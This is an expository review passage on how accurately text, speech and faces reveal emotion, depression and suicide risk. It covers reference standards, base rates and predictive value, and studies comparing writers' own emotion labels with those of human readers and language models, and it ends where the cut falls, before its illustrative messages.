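# How Accurately a Person's Text Reveals Emotion, Distress and Suicide Risk

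## What it means for an inference from text to be valid

Some programs use a person's posts, diary entries or chat messages to estimate what the person feels, whether they have a disorder such as depression, or their risk of suicide. Researchers first did this by counting words, then by training statistical models on labelled examples, and from about 2023 by prompting large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Social networks, schools, crisis lines and chatbot companies now act on these estimates, sometimes by sending help to people who never asked for it. Nobody can observe these states directly, so judging an estimate requires knowing what it was compared with.

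### One message and five claims

Suppose someone posts, "I'm so tired. I can't keep doing this." The writer may be a nurse after a run of night shifts, a parent with a new baby, a person some months into a depression, or a person thinking about suicide. A reader could draw at least five inferences from the post, and each needs its own reference standard, which is what the inference is checked against.

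| Claim | Closest reference standard | Substitutes, from nearer to farther |
|---|---|---|
| The text expresses sadness | The judgment of several competent readers | One reader's judgment; a word count |
| The writer feels sad | The writer's own report at the time | The writer's later recollection; an observer's guess |
| The writer is depressed | A clinician's structured interview | A validated questionnaire; a self-declared diagnosis; membership of a depression forum |
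| The writer is thinking of suicide | The writer's answers to detailed, well-defined questions | A single yes-or-no question; an expert's rating of the text |
| The writer will attempt suicide | Records of what happened afterwards | The writer's stated intention; an expert's rating of risk |

A claim about what a text expresses is easier to check than a claim about what its writer feels, because readers are the proper judges of what words express. Their judgment is a third-party label, a description of the writer's state by someone else. A first-party label, which the writer supplies, is a better check on what the writer feels, and the two labels often differ.

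*Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of what teenagers feel shows up in their messages. Eighty adolescents donated their private Instagram messages and filled in eight questionnaires about the past month. Ten language models read that month's messages and predicted the answers. The best method's predictions tracked the teenagers' answers weakly on questionnaires about things that happen in messages. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, the correlation was 0.38 for talk about mental health, 0.31 for discrimination and 0.27 for bad experiences with peers. For support, belonging, disturbed sleep, problematic internet use and comparing oneself with others, the correlations were between −0.23 and 0.05. After finding messages in which friends listened and offered help, one model predicted a support score of 3.8 for a teenager who had reported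 0. To protect privacy, the researchers used only models they could run on their own secure machines, which excluded the strongest commercial systems. A stronger model might keep better track of who said what to whom, but it would still have only the friends' messages to go on, which show that help was offered but not whether the teenager felt supported.

Inferences about depression can be checked against a wider range of standards. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (Shani and Stade, 2025) ranks a clinician's structured or semi-structured interview highest and accepts a well-tested questionnaire, such as the PHQ-9, a short form about depressive symptoms, as an alternative. Signals that researchers can collect in bulk, such as a post declaring "I have depression" or membership of a depression forum, are much weaker standards. Such a post records an action on social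 media, as *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (2026) points out, and no clinician has verified it. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025) describes a 2019 experiment by Ernala and colleagues in which classifiers trained on signals of this sort did well on data with the same kind of label but poorly on patients whose condition clinicians had assessed.

The better standards have faults too. Shani and Stade note that the PHQ-9, a tool for general practice, produces many false positives in specialist clinics, and that depression questionnaires may partly measure anxiety or general distress. Depression also varies in severity, and people move above and below the diagnostic threshold from week to week, so a yes-or-no label depends somewhat on the day of the assessment.

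Only the person concerned can report whether they are having thoughts of suicide (suicidal ideation, with or without a plan), and their answer depends on the question. Millner, Lee and Nock (2015), in *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, asked more than 1,500 adults a simple yes-or-no question first and detailed questions afterwards. Of those who said yes to suicidal thoughts, 8.8% then described thoughts outside the standard definition. Of those who said yes to a suicide attempt, 11.3% had done something that does not meet the definition of an attempt. Offering a wider choice of answers cut the error by about half.

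Few people who express suicidal thoughts go on to die by suicide. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies covering about 4.7 million people. About 41% of those who later died by suicide had expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed. In the studies that followed a group forward in time, 1.7% of the people who had expressed such thoughts died by suicide, over an average of nine years. Results varied widely between studies, so these figures are rough. Even so, a program that detected suicidal thoughts perfectly would predict deaths poorly, so testing it against ideation cannot replace testing it against later events.

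### Raters who agree and are wrong

Many studies of text report how well raters agree. Agreement between raters is one form of reliability, and another is one rater or model giving the same answer twice. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow the question "can it be repeated?" to describe reliability. The matching question for validity is "is it right?", which here means whether the rating is true of the person. They treat validity as a matter of degree, to be argued for with several kinds of evidence.

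Suppose five raters read "I can't keep doing this" and all mark the writer as sad. Nobody asked the writer, who was laughing about a third failed attempt to assemble a wardrobe. The raters agree perfectly, but they are all wrong because they made the same assumption about the missing context.

A little algebra makes this general. Write each rater's score as

score = true state + shared error + individual error

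Averaging over many raters removes individual errors that scatter around zero. It does not remove a systematic error that the raters share, and such an error does not reduce their agreement. In Jacobs and Wallach's example, repeated readings of an unbiased ruler converge on a person's true height, but the heights people give on dating sites do not, because both sexes overstate and men overstate more. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) calls random error a problem of reliability and systematic error a problem of validity.

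Scores from text can be reproducible without being valid, as a study of political texts shows. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, had a language model score 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI for how much concern they showed about safety, rights and explainability. Five separate runs agreed almost perfectly, above 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical. But the scores correlated at only 0.03 to 0.18 with the same respondents' answers to survey questions on those topics. Part of the gap arises because the model scored how prominently a concern featured in a public document, while the survey asked how strong the concern was. Similarly, how much sadness a person expresses in text can differ from how sad they are.

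*The Proxy Presumption* (2026) audits the 2020 paper that introduced GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments with emotion labels. According to the audit, the GoEmotions paper reports agreement between raters and tests how well models predict the labels, but it doesn't test the labels against real-world criteria outside the dataset.

A measure must still be reliable, because noise hides its true relationship with an outcome. Even when the outcome is measured perfectly, the observable correlation cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a test with a reliability of 0.40, which can correlate with such an outcome at no more than √0.40, or about 0.63.

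### From text to a score

A keyword filter counts how often a text matches a list of words or phrases. LIWC sorts words into psychological categories, and VADER adds rules for emoticons, slang and capital letters, as *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026) describes. The post about being tired might match nothing on a suicide list, while "I'm dying, this video is so funny" would match. A trained classifier learns from a large set of labelled texts. Software converts each text into numbers and adjusts a set of weights until the output, usually between 0 and 1, comes close to the labels. The same weights then score new texts. If observers supplied the labels, the classifier learns to predict the observers' judgments, including the errors they share. A prompted language model can work without a labelled set. The user writes an instruction naming the state and the scale, adds the text, and the model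 generates a category or a number. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, distinguish zero-shot prompting, which uses the instruction alone, from few-shot prompting, which adds worked examples, and from fine-tuning, which trains the model further on labelled cases. They report that accuracy depends heavily on the model and on the wording of the prompt. The model's number also needs checking before it is read as a probability, because Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *The signal is the ceiling*, cite evidence that models bunch their ratings around a few values.

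### Hits, misses and false alarms

To act on a score, someone must choose the threshold above which the system raises a flag. A lower threshold finds more cases but also raises more false alarms, so the right threshold depends on how much harm missed cases and false alarms each do.

Take an invented system that screens 100,000 people for suicidal thoughts. Its sensitivity, also called recall, is 90%, so it flags nine in ten of the people who have such thoughts. Its specificity is 99%, so it leaves unflagged 99 in every 100 people who do not. A counsellor looking at a flag needs a different number: the chance that this person is a true case. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, the share of flagged people who are true cases. It depends on the base rate, the share of true cases in the population being screened:

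PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of the population that the system flags correctly. The denominator is that share plus the share it flags by mistake. Here is the same system applied to two populations of 100,000, such as the users of an ordinary website and the people writing to a crisis line.

| | Base rate 0.15% | Base rate 20% |
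|---|---|---|
| True cases | 150 | 20,000 |
| Cases found | 135 | 18,000 |
| Cases missed | 15 | 2,000 |
| False alarms | about 999 | 800 |
| PPV | about 12% | about 96% |

The system is the same across the columns. But healthy users of the website are so numerous that the 1% it wrongly flags outnumber the 90% of the tiny at-risk group that it correctly flags. Overall accuracy doesn't show this, because a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.85% of the website's users.

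Doctors have long known that a positive result from an accurate test can still probably be wrong when the condition is rare. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, describe an 18-year-old blood donor who tested positive for HIV. The test had a sensitivity near 100% and a specificity of 99.5%, but only about 2 in 10,000 women like her had the virus, so her chance of infection was around 4%.

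The likelihood ratio gives the same answer more quickly. For a positive result, it equals sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), which is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90 for the invented system. Multiplying the odds that a person is a case before a flag by this ratio gives the odds after the flag. On the website, the odds before a flag are 150 to 99,850, or about 0.0015. Multiplying by 90 gives odds of about 0.135, which is a probability of 12%.

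Real systems for predicting suicide and self-harm have ratios far below 90. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) calculated that a ratio of 10 would give a one-year PPV of 0.1% for suicide in the general population, 17% for suicide after a hospital stay for self-harm, and 66% for repeated self-harm in the same hospital group. They also warn about studies that assemble roughly equal numbers of cases and non-cases, which sets the base rate near 50%. One study in their review, of children in emergency departments, had 47% cases and a PPV of 90%. With the same sensitivity (86%) and specificity (92%) but a base rate of 1.5%, the formula gives a PPV of about 14%.

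Papers often report a single summary figure, the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. It doesn't depend on the base rate or describe performance at any one threshold, and *A novel method for interrogating receiver operating characteristic curves* shows that differently shaped curves can have the same area. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compare two made-up hospital warning scores. The score with the higher AUC, 0.93, catches 85% of cases at the threshold they examine, with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 11% and 16 alerts a day per 100 patients. The other, with an AUC of 0.88, catches 70% of cases, with a PPV of 30% and six alerts. Which is better depends on how many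 alerts the staff can answer.

A test's sensitivity and specificity can differ between populations, although textbook accounts such as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treat them as generally stable and expect only the predictive values to change. McHugh and colleagues found that suicidal thoughts, as a sign of later suicide, had a sensitivity of 46% and a specificity of 81% among psychiatric patients, compared with 22% and 96% elsewhere. A system that did well in a clinic therefore needs to be tested again on the public, because correcting for the base rate alone may not be enough.

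### What the text leaves out

A clinician who hears "I'm so tired" also hears whether the voice is flat or laughing, sees the speaker's face, and may know that the speaker lost a job in March. A program with only the post has none of this information, and better software can't recover some of it. Hong and colleagues had GPT models read about 10,000 post-game comments by baseball fans and predict the 0-to-10 rating each fan had given. The best setup came within one point 69% of the time, against 67% for a plain prompt, and moving from GPT 4.1 to the newer GPT 5.2 brought no gain. The content of the comments made a far larger difference. Predictions came within one point for 83% to 86% of plainly positive comments, but for only about 42% to 44% of those that mentioned trouble at the ground. Fans wrote about the queues and the parking, then rated the day highly anyway. A better prompt corrected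 some of the models' tendency to predict ratings that were too low, but the comments often didn't show how much the queue had mattered to the fan.

A model can also err by treating a lack of evidence for a problem as evidence that there is none. In the Instagram study, one model found no statement that social media was causing a teenager anxiety or crowding out other activities, so it predicted a score of 0 for problematic use. The teenager had reported 3.33. Ding and colleagues suggest that a system should be able to answer "insufficient evidence" in such cases, though they have not tested the idea.

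Many people who have suicidal thoughts tell no one. *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours*, by Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues, pooled 94 studies of more than a million people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Fewer than half had told anyone, according to the summary in *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults*, which adds that disclosure was more common in writing online than in speech. That difference supports reading text. But only about 38% of people with suicidal thoughts in the past month had told anyone, as one of the researchers reports in Healthed's *Most people thinking about suicide don’t tell anyone*. A program that relies on open statements will miss people who don't disclose, whatever threshold it uses, though indirect signs may reveal some of them.

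## Emotions in social-media posts: writers' labels against observers' labels

Most programs that name the emotion in a post were trained on posts that strangers had labelled. One widely used collection, *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), contains 58,009 English comments posted on the discussion site Reddit between 2005 and January 2019. The researchers kept comments of 3 to 30 words, filtered out offensive material, and reduced the number of comments from the busiest forums and of those expressing the most common emotions. Three paid readers labelled each comment, and two more did so if no two of the first three chose the same emotion.

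The readers, 82 native English speakers from India, could pick from 27 emotions, including admiration, grief and relief, or choose "neutral". They were asked to mark only the emotions they were reasonably confident the writer had expressed. They saw the comment but not its author or the forum it came from. A reader who was unsure whether the comment expressed any emotion had to choose "neutral", so that label covers both comments without emotion and comments whose emotion the reader could not make out.

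At least two readers agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%. Agreement was highest for gratitude, admiration and amusement, and lowest for grief and nervousness. Demszky and colleagues then trained a classifier on the labels. Its average F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.46 on the full list of emotions and 0.64 when they merged them into six broad groups. *Emo Pillars* (2025) reports 0.55 on the full list for a later classifier.

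All these scores measure how well a program predicts the readers' labels, because nobody asked the commenters what they had felt. Researchers often test newer models the same way. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 the GoEmotions list, told them to identify the emotions "expressed in a given text", and compared their answers with human judgments.

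### Asking the authors

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, recruited 123 social-media users in the United States. The participants sent in screenshots of their own posts from the past year and ticked every emotion on the GoEmotions list that they believed each post expressed. This produced 729 posts labelled by their writers.

Six other people then labelled each post. Three, the in-group readers, shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three, the out-group readers, differed on at least two of these. The researchers also gave five language models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) the same screenshots and matching instructions. They combined the labels within each group by majority vote and compared the result with the author's own labels.

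One author had posted "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." and marked it as love, excitement and optimism. Suppose a reader had chosen love and joy. One of the reader's two labels matches the author's, so precision is 1/2. The reader found one of the author's three emotions, so recall is 1/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.40

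Li and colleagues calculated the three measures for each emotion and then averaged each measure across emotions, so a rare emotion such as grief counts as much as joy.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group readers | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Out-group readers | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models found half of the emotions that writers had marked, while readers found less than a third. But the models were no more precise than the in-group readers, and about six in ten of the models' labels were emotions the writer had not chosen. For the out-group readers, the median F1 per post was zero, so on at least half of the posts their majority vote included none of the writer's emotions.

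Majority voting probably explains part of the models' lead in recall. A label counts only if most of a small group choose it from 28 options, and readers who all sense something pleasant may split between joy, excitement and optimism. The models generally agreed with one another more than the readers did, so voting would have removed fewer of their labels. When Li and colleagues scored readers individually, average recall was 0.39 for in-group readers and 0.35 for out-group readers, with precision of 0.32 and 0.30. These figures are averaged over posts rather than emotions, so they are not strictly comparable with the table, but they suggest that voting discards some of the emotions individual readers notice.

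Knowing the writer's age group, gender and race helped readers a little. Giving the models the same information also made a statistically significant difference, but the median F1 stayed at 0.40.

In the posts that everyone read correctly, the writer stated the emotion outright, with words such as "happy" or "thank you". Badly misread posts often had no strong cue in the wording, like the one about the dove, or came from Reddit discussions that the readers could not see. In many other misread posts, the writer had chosen "neutral" although the wording looked emotional. A reader who doesn't know the writer can't tell whether an exclamation mark shows emotion or is a habit of style.

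These results are limited as evidence of what writers felt. Writers labelled the emotion they thought their post expressed, which may differ from what they felt while writing it, and some did so months later. Only 44% of the posts were text alone. The rest included images, so the scores do not isolate what people can learn from words. Some writers seemed to label carelessly, but Li and colleagues kept their labels because no outsider can verify them. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

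### Customers who say thank you

Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, came closer to measuring felt emotion, using only written messages. They had 179 people play customers of airlines, travel agencies, online shops and telephone companies. The participants believed they were typing to a chatbot, but a hidden human operator wrote the replies and steered each conversation towards a good, neutral or bad ending. Afterwards, the participants labelled their own emotions in their first conversation, and three outside annotators labelled the same messages.

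Labat and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.61 among the annotators and averaged 0.21 between the annotators and the participants.

Annotators can agree on a label and still be wrong about what the writer felt, as gratitude shows. The annotators agreed on it almost perfectly, at 0.96. But of the messages that an annotator or the participant marked as grateful, only 28% were marked by both, and 56% were marked by the annotator alone. People type "thank you" to end a conversation politely, whether or not they feel grateful. By contrast, only the participant reported relief, fear and admiration in more than 70% of cases.

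Some of the disagreement is about what a label means. Annotators often marked "desire" where a customer asked for something, and in 91% of those cases the participant had not marked it. A person who wants to change a flight may not think of that desire as an emotion. The participants were also acting out a problem they did not have, so their feelings may have been weaker than those of real customers, or different.

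### Newer models and a direct question

Researchers tested a newer model against writers' own ratings in SemEval-2026 Task 2, a competition in which programs read short texts by American service workers. The workers had answered "How are you feeling?" and rated their own valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they felt) and arousal (how calm or stirred up they were). The training data contained 2,764 entries from 137 people. About half were short essays, and the rest were lists of feeling words.

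*UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that ranked first of 25 in this task. The team gave GPT-5 a set of rated examples, from the same writer where possible, and asked it to choose an emotion word, which they converted into numbers. On new texts, its ratings correlated with the writers' at 0.67 for valence and 0.55 for arousal. The organisers' baseline, a simple model built on the older BERT system, reached 0.56 and 0.30.

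These correlations can't be compared directly with the F1 scores of Li and colleagues, because rating how pleasant someone feels is a different task from choosing among 28 labels. Emotion was also unusually easy to detect in these texts, because people who answer a question about their feelings are trying to tell the reader how they feel, whereas the dove's owner was writing to introduce the bird.

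The improvement in predicting arousal came largely from writers whose earlier entries and ratings were available to the model. Two people may both write "fine" when one rates their arousal high and the other rates it low, and a few past examples can show how each person tends to use the word. So part of the apparent improvement in reading the text comes from information about the writer that the text doesn't contain.

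In a second task, entrants predicted how a writer's ratings would change from one entry to the next. Hryhoryeva and colleagues also won this task, with a model that used each writer's recent ratings and ignored the text. Adding the text made its predictions worse. Past ratings are useful here partly because someone who has just given the highest possible rating can only stay there or go down. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about any system meant to predict a change in mood from someone's latest message.

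### What training on observers' labels costs

Writers' ratings are scarce, so developers commonly train models on observers' ratings and hope that the models also predict what writers feel. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested this on speech instead of posts, using separate models for the sound and the transcripts. The models were trained on observers' ratings of podcast clips, then tested on 273 unscripted monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings immediately afterwards. The researchers measured agreement with a coefficient that resembles a correlation but also falls when one set of ratings is consistently higher than the other. "Activation" means the same as arousal.

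| Comparison on the monologues | Valence | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript models against observers | 0.62 to 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Sound model against observers | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Transcript models against speakers | 0.31 to 0.32 | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| Sound model against speakers | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Observers against speakers | 0.35 | −0.18 |

For valence, the transcript models were half as accurate at predicting speakers' own ratings as at predicting observers' ratings. A likely reason is that observers' ratings agreed with the speakers' at only 0.35 (last row), so a model that copied the observers perfectly would reach 0.35. For activation, the sound model predicted fairly well how excited observers would rate a speaker, but those ratings had almost no relation to how excited the speaker reported being. Two general-purpose language models, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-32B, had no extra training on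 observers' labels. Only one gave usable answers for whole monologues, and it did about as well as the transcript models, at 0.34 for valence and 0.04 for activation.

Agreement was higher in a collection of acted conversations, where the performers rated their emotions after watching recordings of themselves. Observers agreed with them at 0.78 for valence and 0.56 for activation. El-Tawil and colleagues suspect that the delay explains the difference. A person who watches their own recording is partly an observer too. The writers in Li and colleagues' study also looked back at old posts, so their labels may be closer to a reader's impression than labels made at the time would have been.

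Agreement between a model's emotion ratings and speakers' own depended heavily on how much the subject mattered to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B score each sample from 1 to 5 for personal significance, with real events in the speaker's own life scoring higher than hypothetical or distant ones. For monologues, the same model's valence ratings agreed with the speakers' at 0.8 for level 5, 0.49 for level 4, and close to zero for levels 1 and 2. The speakers did not rate significance themselves, and the researchers checked only a tenth of the model's scores for obvious errors. Some groups may also be small, since the 273 monologues were spread over five levels. If the pattern holds, a system's accuracy is much higher for people describing their own troubles than for people making small talk, and a single accuracy figure does not show that difference.

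### Emotion words and daily mood

Before language models, many psychologists tracked mood by counting emotion words with LIWC, a program that sorts words into categories. *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015) compared these counts with a separate measure of emotion for 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users, and found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2.

A harder test of emotion-word counts is whether they track changes in one person's feelings. In *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into…*, Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) reported four studies in which young adults recorded how they felt throughout the day. These self-reports and the emotion words in the participants' Facebook posts did not predict each other. Simulations with many more observations produced significant relationships, but in three of six models they ran in the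 wrong direction. Human judges' ratings of how emotional the same posts were did consistently predict how the writers felt, so the posts contained information that the word counts missed.

Sun and colleagues (2020), in *The Language of Well-Being*, found much the same in conversation. Their main analysis covered 185 students who wore a device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes and who reported their emotions four times a day. Across 1,579 matched moments, LIWC's emotion scores for the transcripts had no significant association with the students' reports. Students did report feeling better when they talked more, with a standardised association of 0.20, which can be read much like a correlation. The judgements of research assistants who listened to the recordings matched the students' reports more closely than LIWC's scores did, with associations of 0.37 for positive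 emotion and 0.16 for negative emotion.

The listeners had the advantage of hearing tone of voice, while LIWC had only a transcript. But much of LIWC's inaccuracy comes from counting words without considering their context. For example, it counts "great" as a positive word in "a great disaster". In an earlier study that Sun and colleagues cite, people checked 1,000 uses of LIWC's emotion words in context and judged about 30% of them misleading.

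Counting emotion words can work when people set out to describe an inner experience. They have more reason to put feelings into words than a student ordering lunch does. *The words of our inner worlds* found that LIWC scores tracked people's own ratings of emotion in reports of dreams and wandering thoughts.

### Reading a stranger's mind from a transcript

Psychologists use the term "empathic accuracy" for how well one person infers what another is thinking and feeling from moment to moment. In the standard method, which William Ickes and colleagues developed around 1990, researchers film someone in conversation. That person then watches the recording, pauses it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes it down. Strangers watch the same recording, stop at the same points and guess what the person wrote. Researchers score how closely each guess matches this first-party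 label, which is in the person's own words and can hold more detail than a tick beside "joy".

Hodges and Kezer (2021), in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, review experiments that removed one source of information at a time. In a 2007 experiment by Hall and Schmid Mast, people who heard only the sound were about as accurate as people who also saw the picture. People who had only a transcript were less accurate than both groups, but more accurate than people who had only silent video. Words therefore provide much of the information strangers can use, and the voice adds to it. Reading a transcript is also harder work than listening, which may explain part of the gap between the transcript and sound-only groups.

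The same research calls a thought "transparent" when what someone says aloud matches what is in their head at that moment. Strangers infer transparent thoughts more accurately, however skilled they are. Low transparency need not involve deceit, because a speaker may be cautious, polite or thinking about something else. The SemEval entries were written in answer to a question about feelings, so they are probably far more transparent than ordinary posts. Monologues about the speaker's own life are probably also more transparent than talk about distant topics.

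When a person's words reveal little, people rely on what they assume about that person's group. Hodges and Kezer asked 326 White American students to infer the thoughts of nine men who had grown up in the Middle East. Students who relied on stereotypes were more accurate, which the researchers had not expected. Guesses that stayed close to what the man said were also more accurate. Stereotypes help only when they are roughly true, and the ones in this study were less negative than the researchers had expected. A model may work in a similar way, by predicting what most people would feel. This can make it accurate on average, but it will be wrong about the people who feel something else.

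### How much is model error

Some of the shortfall clearly comes from the program. Human judges predicted mood from Facebook posts when LIWC could not, so the posts contained information about mood that LIWC missed. Language models have removed much of that error, and further improvements in the models now seem to help less. When Hryhoryeva and colleagues ran one of their prompts on both GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-5, the correlation for valence rose from 0.63 to 0.67, and for arousal only from 0.35 to 0.36. Tee's (2026) much smaller system, in *Khaleesiyali at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, combined a language model from the BERT family with a dictionary of emotion ratings. It averaged 0.55 in the competition, compared with about 0.61 for the winning GPT-5 entry.

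Errors in the self-reports account for another part of the gap, perhaps a modest one. In Sun and colleagues' study, the students' reports of positive emotion had a reliability of 0.84 and the listeners' ratings 0.85. The usual correction for noise divides the observed association, here 0.37, by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This raises the association to about 0.44, so most of the gap between listeners and students remains.

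No experiment here proves that the remaining failures come from information missing from the text. The models in Li and colleagues' study found emotions that human readers had missed, and a later model may find more, so human performance is not an upper limit. The circumstances of the failures do suggest missing information, because they are more common where the wording is flat, where the topic matters little to the speaker, and where readers see a reply without the discussion around it. *Emo Pillars* cites a 2023 analysis of GoEmotions which found that more labels fit a comment when readers lack its context.

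A program could recover some of that information by reading the whole Reddit thread, or a few earlier posts alongside the writer's own ratings of them, as GPT-5 did in the competition. Other information was never written down. The post about Toki doesn't show whether the owner feels optimistic or feels only love, and without more information, a better model could only guess from how new dove owners usually feel.

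## The objection that expression does not reveal inner states

Some critics argue that outward signs do not track feelings closely enough for any person or program to infer one from the other. They developed this argument about faces, which many commercial products analyse in affective computing, the field that builds systems to detect and respond to emotion. Microsoft, for example, advertised software that analysed video of a person's face and returned confidence scores for eight states, including anger, contempt and fear. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence behind such products.

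### Scowling and anger

Barrett and colleagues review the evidence for the common belief that each of six emotions has its own facial configuration, so that a scowl reveals anger and a smile reveals happiness. They require the evidence to pass four tests before anyone infers an emotion from a face.

| Test | Question about a scowl | What the research on faces shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Do people usually scowl when angry? | Weak evidence for spontaneous movements |
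| Specificity | Do people rarely scowl when they are not angry? | Unknown for adults, because most studies do not report it |
| Generalisability | Does the link hold in other studies, settings and cultures? | Limited evidence |
| Validity | Was the person really angry? | Studies almost never address this |

"Reliability" here means sensitivity, the share of angry episodes in which people scowl, and has nothing to do with agreement between raters.

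The main figures come from a 2018 meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols, which covered 76 studies and 4,487 people. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, with a range of 11% to 35% for single emotions. Barrett told The Verge, in an interview excerpted by the Association for Psychological Science, that angry people scowl less than 30% of the time. In the review, 20% to 39% counts as weak evidence and at least 70% is needed for strong evidence. That scale is adapted from a 1999 paper co-written by Dacher Keltner, now a prominent defender of the view that expressions carry consistent signals.

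A scowl could be informative despite low sensitivity, depending on how often people scowl when they are not angry. Suppose, for illustration, that people are angry in 5% of moments, scowl in 30% of those, and scowl in 5% of all other moments. Then only 24% of scowls would come from anger, and the rest from something else, such as concentration or confusion.

A person's expression can also depend more on social interaction than on feeling. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won, researchers looked for the smile that raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, long considered a mark of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second smiled this way. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the fighter reported being. People in different cultures can also interpret the same expression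 differently. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read the wide-eyed, gasping face, the supposed expression of fear, as a threat to attack.

Validity is difficult to establish because there is no independent measure of anger. Heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity do not consistently distinguish one emotion from another across studies. Researchers therefore rely on participants' reports, observers' judgments, or their own assumptions about how a situation will make people feel. Research on text also lacks an independent measure of emotion.

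Barrett and colleagues conclude that the products detect facial movements and that it is premature to infer from these movements what people feel. They believe more sophisticated algorithms would not help while the input remains a face without its context. But they think that many measurements of one person, taken across many situations and combined with information about the surroundings, might eventually identify emotions well.

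### Two theories and a reply

The two sides of the dispute disagree about what an emotion is. Basic-emotion theory, whose best-known advocate is the psychologist Paul Ekman, holds that each basic emotion has a typical expression and that people vary around it. On this view, if an angry person smiles, something has interfered with the scowl, such as a rule of politeness or an effort at self-control. The theory of constructed emotion, which Barrett developed, treats "anger" as a name for a varied collection of episodes, each of which the brain puts together from bodily sensations, the situation and concepts learned from other people. On this account, anger has no standard expression, and an angry person may smile because smiling is useful in that situation.

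A basic-emotion theorist can accept the 22% figure and attribute it to masking and weak laboratory stimuli. Barrett and colleagues reply that the variation is too large for those factors to explain. Whichever theory is right, a product that analyzes only the face will miss an angry person who smiles.

Keltner and the psychologist Alan Cowen instead argue that six emotions and six posed faces are too crude a test. In a 2019 paper with two colleagues, they proposed more than 20 expressions that combine the face with other signals. Their later study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions, largely from North America, Europe and Japan, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish one emotional experience from another. To identify the movements in each dimension, the researchers used a neural network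 to measure 36 face and head movements once a second, then averaged the measurements over each clip.

This is good evidence that faces carry more information than a check for six fixed poses would find, but weaker evidence that software can tell what an individual feels. A pattern may distinguish amusement from awe across tens of thousands of clips and still be wrong about most of the people it flags, for the same reason that a measure with a respectable correlation can have a poor positive predictive value.

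Other recent work found less consistency. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) found little sign that people in a Tanzanian foraging society read faces as the common view predicts. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, say the question is still debated and argue that researchers should study the moving body in its context. The two camps are fairly close on that last point, since both expect a single image of a face to be a poor guide.

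### From faces to words

A person can write "I'm angry because you forgot," which names the feeling and its cause, and can add how long it has lasted. A scowl can accompany anger but doesn't provide these details. When someone sincerely says that they are sad, other people ordinarily need a strong reason to contradict them, a principle philosophers call first-person authority. A program that picks out such a statement is relaying the person's own account of the feeling, whereas a program that reads a scowl is guessing the feeling from an expression it may have caused.

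That authority has limits. Barrett and colleagues point out that people can have an emotion without being aware of it, and that people with alexithymia struggle to put feelings into words. The authority also applies only to sincere statements people make about themselves, and the words alone may not show whether a statement is sincere or about the writer. People joke, quote, write fiction, perform and conceal, and an idiom that is harmless in one group can sound alarming in another. Three invented messages illustrate the problem.

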